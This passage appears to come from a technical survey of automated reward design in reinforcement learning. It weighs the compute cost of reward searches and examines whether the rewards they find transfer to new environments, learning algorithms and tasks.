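Papers often give all methods the same amount of training in the final run but don't count the training used in the search. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* presents DERL, which trains a small language model to compose rewards, using the scores of the resulting agents as feedback. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, the search took 128 training runs of 40 epochs (passes through the training tasks) each. The final agent then trained for 100 epochs, and the baselines for 100 or 150. Even allowing for its smaller training set, the search used more than 25 times as much training as any baseline.

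In a fairer test in the same paper, DERL beat random search and an untrained language model that used the same amount of computation. A larger search was not always better. A variant that picks a new reward for each stage of training used only as much computation as eight full runs, and its agents solved 91.8% of the familiar household tasks, compared with 91.0% for the version with the larger search.

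The count of candidates should include failures. Li and colleagues rightly counted every attempted candidate toward the budget, even if its code crashed. Some of their searches still ended before 128 candidates, so the budgets were not exactly equal. Whole searches can fail too. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. Jaswal and colleagues' result on their hardest grid world was the best of five searches, so it took 150 candidates, not 30.

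The baseline needs its own search, as LIRPG's 24 settings on Atari showed. If the result is a single trained agent, the plain learner should get as many attempts at producing one as the search had. The count should also include the trial and error behind a hand-written reward.

Retesting the winning reward function takes little compute compared with the search. Ten new training runs add 8% to a search of 133 runs and 1% to one of 1,000.

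Whether a search saves compute depends on how often engineers reuse its result. Suppose a search takes 128 training runs and finds a reward that halves the length of every later run. It would take 256 later runs to save as much compute as the search used, and an engineer who needs only one agent would do better to train longer with the old reward. On the two-handed tasks, however, agents rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time on average, and more training with that reward might not have helped.

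## Whether a found reward works for other tasks and learners

The computation spent on a search is easier to justify if engineers can reuse the reward it found. Researchers call this reuse generalisation or transfer, but they use these words for four different tests.

| Question | Carried over | New |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trained agent work in a new place? | The policy | The surroundings |
| Does the reward train another agent? | The reward | The agent, which starts untrained |
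| Does the reward suit a different learner? | The reward | The learning algorithm or its settings |
| Does the reward suit a different task? | The reward | The task |

Passing one of these tests is weak evidence of passing the others. A policy that works in an unfamiliar building has learned more than the layout of the building it trained in, but the reward that trained it might still fail to train a second agent.

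The easiest test of a reward is to train another agent on the same task with the same algorithm. Eureka's final rewards passed this test, but LIRPG's were never tested this way.

### A trained robot in new buildings

AutoRL's main transfer result is about policies. Chiang and colleagues trained their navigation agents on one small office floor, then tested them without further training in simulations of three other buildings, about 7 to 30 times as large. The goal was 5 to 10 metres from the start for point-to-point navigation and at least 35 metres away for path following.

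| Method | Path following | Point-to-point |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRL | 98.7% | 89% |
| Hand-tuned agent | 88.3% | 86.5% |
| Dynamic window approach | 80% | About 71% |

The dynamic window approach is a standard planner that involves no learning. At every moment it compares the speeds and turns the robot could manage next and picks the best. The paper's headline gains of 23% for path following and 26% for point-to-point navigation are relative to this planner. (The 71% in the table follows from the 26%.)

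Compared with the hand-tuned agents, AutoRL gained 10.4 percentage points in path following and 2.5 in point-to-point navigation. If Chiang and colleagues ran 100 tests in each building, the standard error of the point-to-point gain is about 2.7 points, so that gain could easily be chance. The gain in path following is too large for that. The hand-tuned agents kept switching between driving forwards and backwards, which made their routes longer. Driving backwards was also less safe, because the laser doesn't cover the area behind the robot.

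AutoRL's policies also coped with up to 40 moving obstacles, although they had trained without any. On a real robot, the path-following policy completed an 80-metre route three times without a collision. These results are good evidence that the policies transfer. But nobody trained a new agent in the new buildings, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward weights found on the small floor would work for training elsewhere.

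### New actions and a new algorithm

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* tests the reward itself. The researchers took the reward network they had trained over many lifetimes in Random ABC, the grid world where an agent has to find out which object is worth most. They then used it to train agents that differed from the original ones in one of three ways:

- Permuted actions: left and right change places, and so do up and down.
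- Added actions: the agent can also move diagonally.
- A different algorithm: the agent uses Q-learning, whereas the reward network had trained only with actor-critic agents, which follow a policy gradient.

The learned reward helped in all three cases. The researchers say this is because the reward responds to changes in the agent's state and not to the action that caused them.

If that is right, permuting the actions barely tests the reward. An untrained agent hasn't learned which action moves it left, so changing the labels can't make learning harder. The diagonal moves and Q-learning are better tests, because they change how an agent explores or how it turns rewards into behaviour.

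Permuted actions are a much harder test for a method that transfers a policy, such as RL². The researchers also tested MAML, which looks for starting weights that let a policy adapt to a new task in a few updates. With the original actions, RL² learned faster than agents with the learned reward, but those agents eventually came close to RL² and overtook MAML.

After the permutation, both transferred policies performed badly because every learned move now took the agent in the opposite direction. The researchers couldn't apply these policies at all to agents that could move diagonally or used Q-learning.

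However, RL² had trained with only one set of labels. Four moves can be labelled in 24 ways, and a recurrent policy trained on all of them could probably identify the right one after a few steps. The result therefore shows that a learned reward still works when the labels change, without special training, but not that a policy could never learn to handle the change.

### Different weights for SAC and PPO

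In theory, the best reward depends on the agent that learns from it. AutoRL's results for Walker, a simulated pair of legs, appear to be an example. When Faust and colleagues searched for the reward that made Walker travel farthest, the best weights with SAC were 0.975 on control cost, which penalises effort, and 0.463 on forward speed. With PPO, they were 0.048 and 0.714. Relative to speed, the penalty on effort was about 30 times as heavy with SAC as with PPO.

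Each of these rewards comes from the single best of up to 1,000 trials, though, and another search might have picked quite different weights. The ratios for all four bodies show no clear pattern:

| Control cost relative to achievement | SAC, distance or height | PPO, distance or height | SAC, standard return | PPO, standard return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.45 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Walker | 2.1 | 0.07 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
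| Humanoid Standup | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Humanoid | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

With distance or height as the objective, SAC has the higher ratio on two bodies and PPO on the other two. On Walker, the ratio for PPO rises from 0.07 to 2.6 when the objective changes to the standard return, and the two algorithms then differ by a factor of only 1.5. Some of this variation may be real, since a different objective can require a different reward. But Dierkes and colleagues found that many different weights work about equally well when the learning settings suit them, so which weights win is then largely chance.

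Training PPO with the reward weights found for SAC, and SAC with those found for PPO, would directly test whether a found reward works for other learners. Faust and colleagues didn't report such a test.

### How rewards rank with different learners

Booth and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a version of the Hungry-Thirsty task with 200-step episodes. As before, a thirsty agent can't eat, and only steps without hunger count towards its score. A reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The researchers chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded reward functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, leaving 5,196 to test.

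They trained ten Q-learning agents on every reward function, then repeated this with other discount factors and another learning rate. To compare algorithms, which took far more computation, they used 107 reward functions that experts had written in another part of the study. They trained agents on these with Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks.

The researchers then ranked the rewards separately for each learner and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. To calculate τ for two rankings, they took the share of reward pairs that appear in the same order in both and subtracted the share that appear in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

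| Learners compared | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning, learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

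Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two learners rank 56% of reward pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings from PPO and A2C, which are similar algorithms, matched most closely. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the true objective.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because ten agents per reward give a noisy ranking, and noise pulls τ towards zero even if the learners agree. The τ between two batches of runs with the same learner would be a useful baseline.

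Booth and colleagues' repeat runs are stronger evidence. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 new runs per setting, Q-learning agents trained on it avoided hunger for about 47 steps per episode with γ = 0.8, but only about 6 with γ = 0.99. The researchers also compared the best reward for one setting with the top three from another, and it was significantly better in 16 of 18 such comparisons.

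The repeat runs also show that selection exaggerates such differences. The researchers picked out one reward function because it worked much better with DDQN than with A2C. In the first ten runs, the DDQN agents avoided hunger for 46 steps per episode and the A2C agents for almost none. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 28 and 3, so the difference was real but about half as large.

Thirty experts in the study each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least when food and water were in adjacent corners. Booth and colleagues conclude that 15 of the 22 had overfitted their reward to their learner, because a reward they had tried earlier did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is weaker evidence than the computer experiments because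 the researchers didn't check whether the submitted reward was the better one with the expert's own algorithm and settings, so some of the 15 may simply have chosen badly.

These results all come from one small grid world. Still, if changing the discount factor can reorder the rewards, it is risky to use a reward found with one learner to compare others. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. They also suggest that AutoRL would do better to search for the reward and the network together, which fits Dierkes and colleagues' later results on joint tuning.

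### When the task changes

Even a small change to a task can make a reward function wrong. Of the 30 experts' rewards, 25 led an ideal agent to behave as intended when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. One expert gave 0.5 points for being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is still to go and eat if the food is close, but if it is far away, the best policy is to stay at the water and collect 0.5 points per step, because the agent would probably get thirsty on the way. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the chance of arriving without getting thirsty is 73% for a walk of 3 steps and 39% for a walk of 9.

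Metoyer tested the CMA-ES reward on a new task, in which the agent has to find a key and open a locked door. It scored 0.457, while the task reward alone scored close to zero. But an earlier reward by Metoyer, which counts only key pickups and the opening of the locked door, scored 0.768. All 20 agents trained on that earlier reward solved the task, compared with 4 of 20 for the CMA-ES reward. The CMA-ES reward responds to any pickup and any door, so it carries over to new tasks but gives the agent less precise guidance. Metoyer points out that this evidence comes from a single task.

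### Curiosity programs found in a grid world

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest test of reusing a reward on new tasks, in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*. They searched for programs that compute an exploration bonus, which is easier to reuse because most tasks require exploration. Each program could contain up to seven operations, including small neural networks that keep learning while the agent trains. The same program can run in very different environments because it builds an image network if the agent sees images and an ordinary network if the agent receives a list of numbers.

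The search used a task that needs little computation, in which an agent moves through a grid world for 2,500 steps and is scored by the number of different squares it visits. After removing duplicates and programs that couldn't work, the researchers had about 52,000 candidates. They tested half of them, most promising first, which took 13 days on one graphics card.

The best program, FAST, trains a network to predict the agent's last action from the state it led to. It then compares the network's predictions for the old and new states, and gives the agent a large bonus when they differ. The program contains no facts about the grid world, and its network is trained from scratch in every new environment.

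The grid world had no task reward, so the researchers also needed a rule for combining the bonus i with the task reward r. They searched for one on a simulated lunar lander, and the best of 2,500 candidates was

r̂ = [(1 + i − t/T) · i + (t/T) · r] / (1 + i)

where t is the current step and T is the length of the agent's life. With a bonus of 0.1 and a task reward of 1, the agent receives 0.1 at the start of its life, 0.51 halfway through and 0.92 at the end. It therefore explores first and concentrates on the task later.

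Alet and colleagues tested the 2,000 best programs on the lunar lander and on Acrobot, the two-link arm. More than 90% of those with a clearly good score in the grid world also did well on both. The researchers then trained agents with the best 16 programs on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, for 500,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per episode, as a range of one standard deviation around the mean:

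| Bonus | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant or random | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| The 16 best programs | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Three published methods | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

The programs clearly transferred, since they did about as well on the robots as hand-designed exploration methods. It is less clear that a bonus was necessary on the robots. Every agent, including those with a constant bonus of zero, used the combining rule from the lunar lander. With i = 0, the rule reduces to (t/T) · r, so these agents received almost no reward early in training. The comparison did not include an ordinary PPO agent that received the full task reward from the start.

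For learned update rules, the tests of DiscoRL on unfamiliar games go further, but they don't involve a reused reward.

### Reusing rewards that language models wrote

Reward code written by a language model usually refers to the objects in its task. For example, a reward based on the distance between a robot's hands and the handles of a pot can't run in a task without a pot. Methods such as Eureka and R²E therefore write new code for each task. Nobody appears to have trained agents with such a reward, unchanged, in a clearly different task.

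The closest test of transfer keeps the task and changes the conditions. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a simulated human body with 700 muscles. One model generates comments on videos of the body moving, and another revises the reward code. The researchers reused a reward developed for walking on flat ground, without changes, in three other settings. They compared how far the body walked in 10 seconds with this reward and with one developed for each setting.

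| Setting | Reward from flat ground | Reward for this setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 2.41 m | 2.76 m |
| Slope | 1.99 m | 2.25 m |
| Weakened leg muscles | 5.12 m | 4.8 m |

On rough ground and slopes, the reused reward led to about an eighth less distance than rewards searched for in those settings. With the weakened muscles, the reused reward did slightly better. Soedarmadji and colleagues see this as robustness, but the search for the weakened muscles may just have stopped at a mediocre reward.

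In these tests, a planner rather than a trained policy controlled the body. The planner works out new movements from the reward in each setting, so the results don't show whether the reward would train a learning agent there. The researchers did test this for one task, pouring from a bottle, and a reward developed with the planner successfully trained a reinforcement learning agent without further tuning. They didn't compare that reward with one developed for the learner.

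*RLDISCOVER* (2026) offers indirect evidence, because its language models evolve learning programs and not just rewards. The researchers evolved four programs, each on one walking task, and tested each on eight others. Three beat the standard program on six or seven of the eight, but the fourth did so on only two. Such failures may occur because fixed constants don't suit tasks with larger or smaller rewards. Reward code with fixed constants would have the same problem.

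Other methods reuse knowledge about rewards but write new code for the new task. In *READY* (2026), a language model adapts a reward from one task to another during the search, and the adapted reward replaces the worst candidate for the second task. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), Yang, Tong and colleagues looked for knowledge that applies to a whole family of tasks. They trained agents on 14 robot-hand tasks with many different reward weights, recorded how each term affected success, and used the results to build a graph of which quantities influence which. A language model then used the graph to write rewards for six new tasks, leaving out terms that the graph marked as misleading.

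The rewards for two of the new tasks, catching an object and lifting a pot, reached success rates of 0.92 and 0.87. Both were higher than Eureka's, although Eureka had four rounds of revision, each taking about an hour on eight graphics cards. Without the graph, the same language model scored close to zero on pot lifting.

Yang and colleagues call this "zero-shot" because the model never revises its rewards. It still writes 16 candidates per task, and finding the best one requires training agents on them. The method therefore saves compute by skipping the later rounds, and this saving has to offset the compute for the training runs used to build the graph.

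A graph like this can also be too coarse, because it only links quantities to success and leaves out details that can affect whether a term helps. Yang and colleagues give the pot's upward speed as an example of a misleading term, because rewarding it made training collapse. Yet the successful pot-lifting reward of Chang and colleagues included a bonus for upward speed, applied only while the pot was still low.
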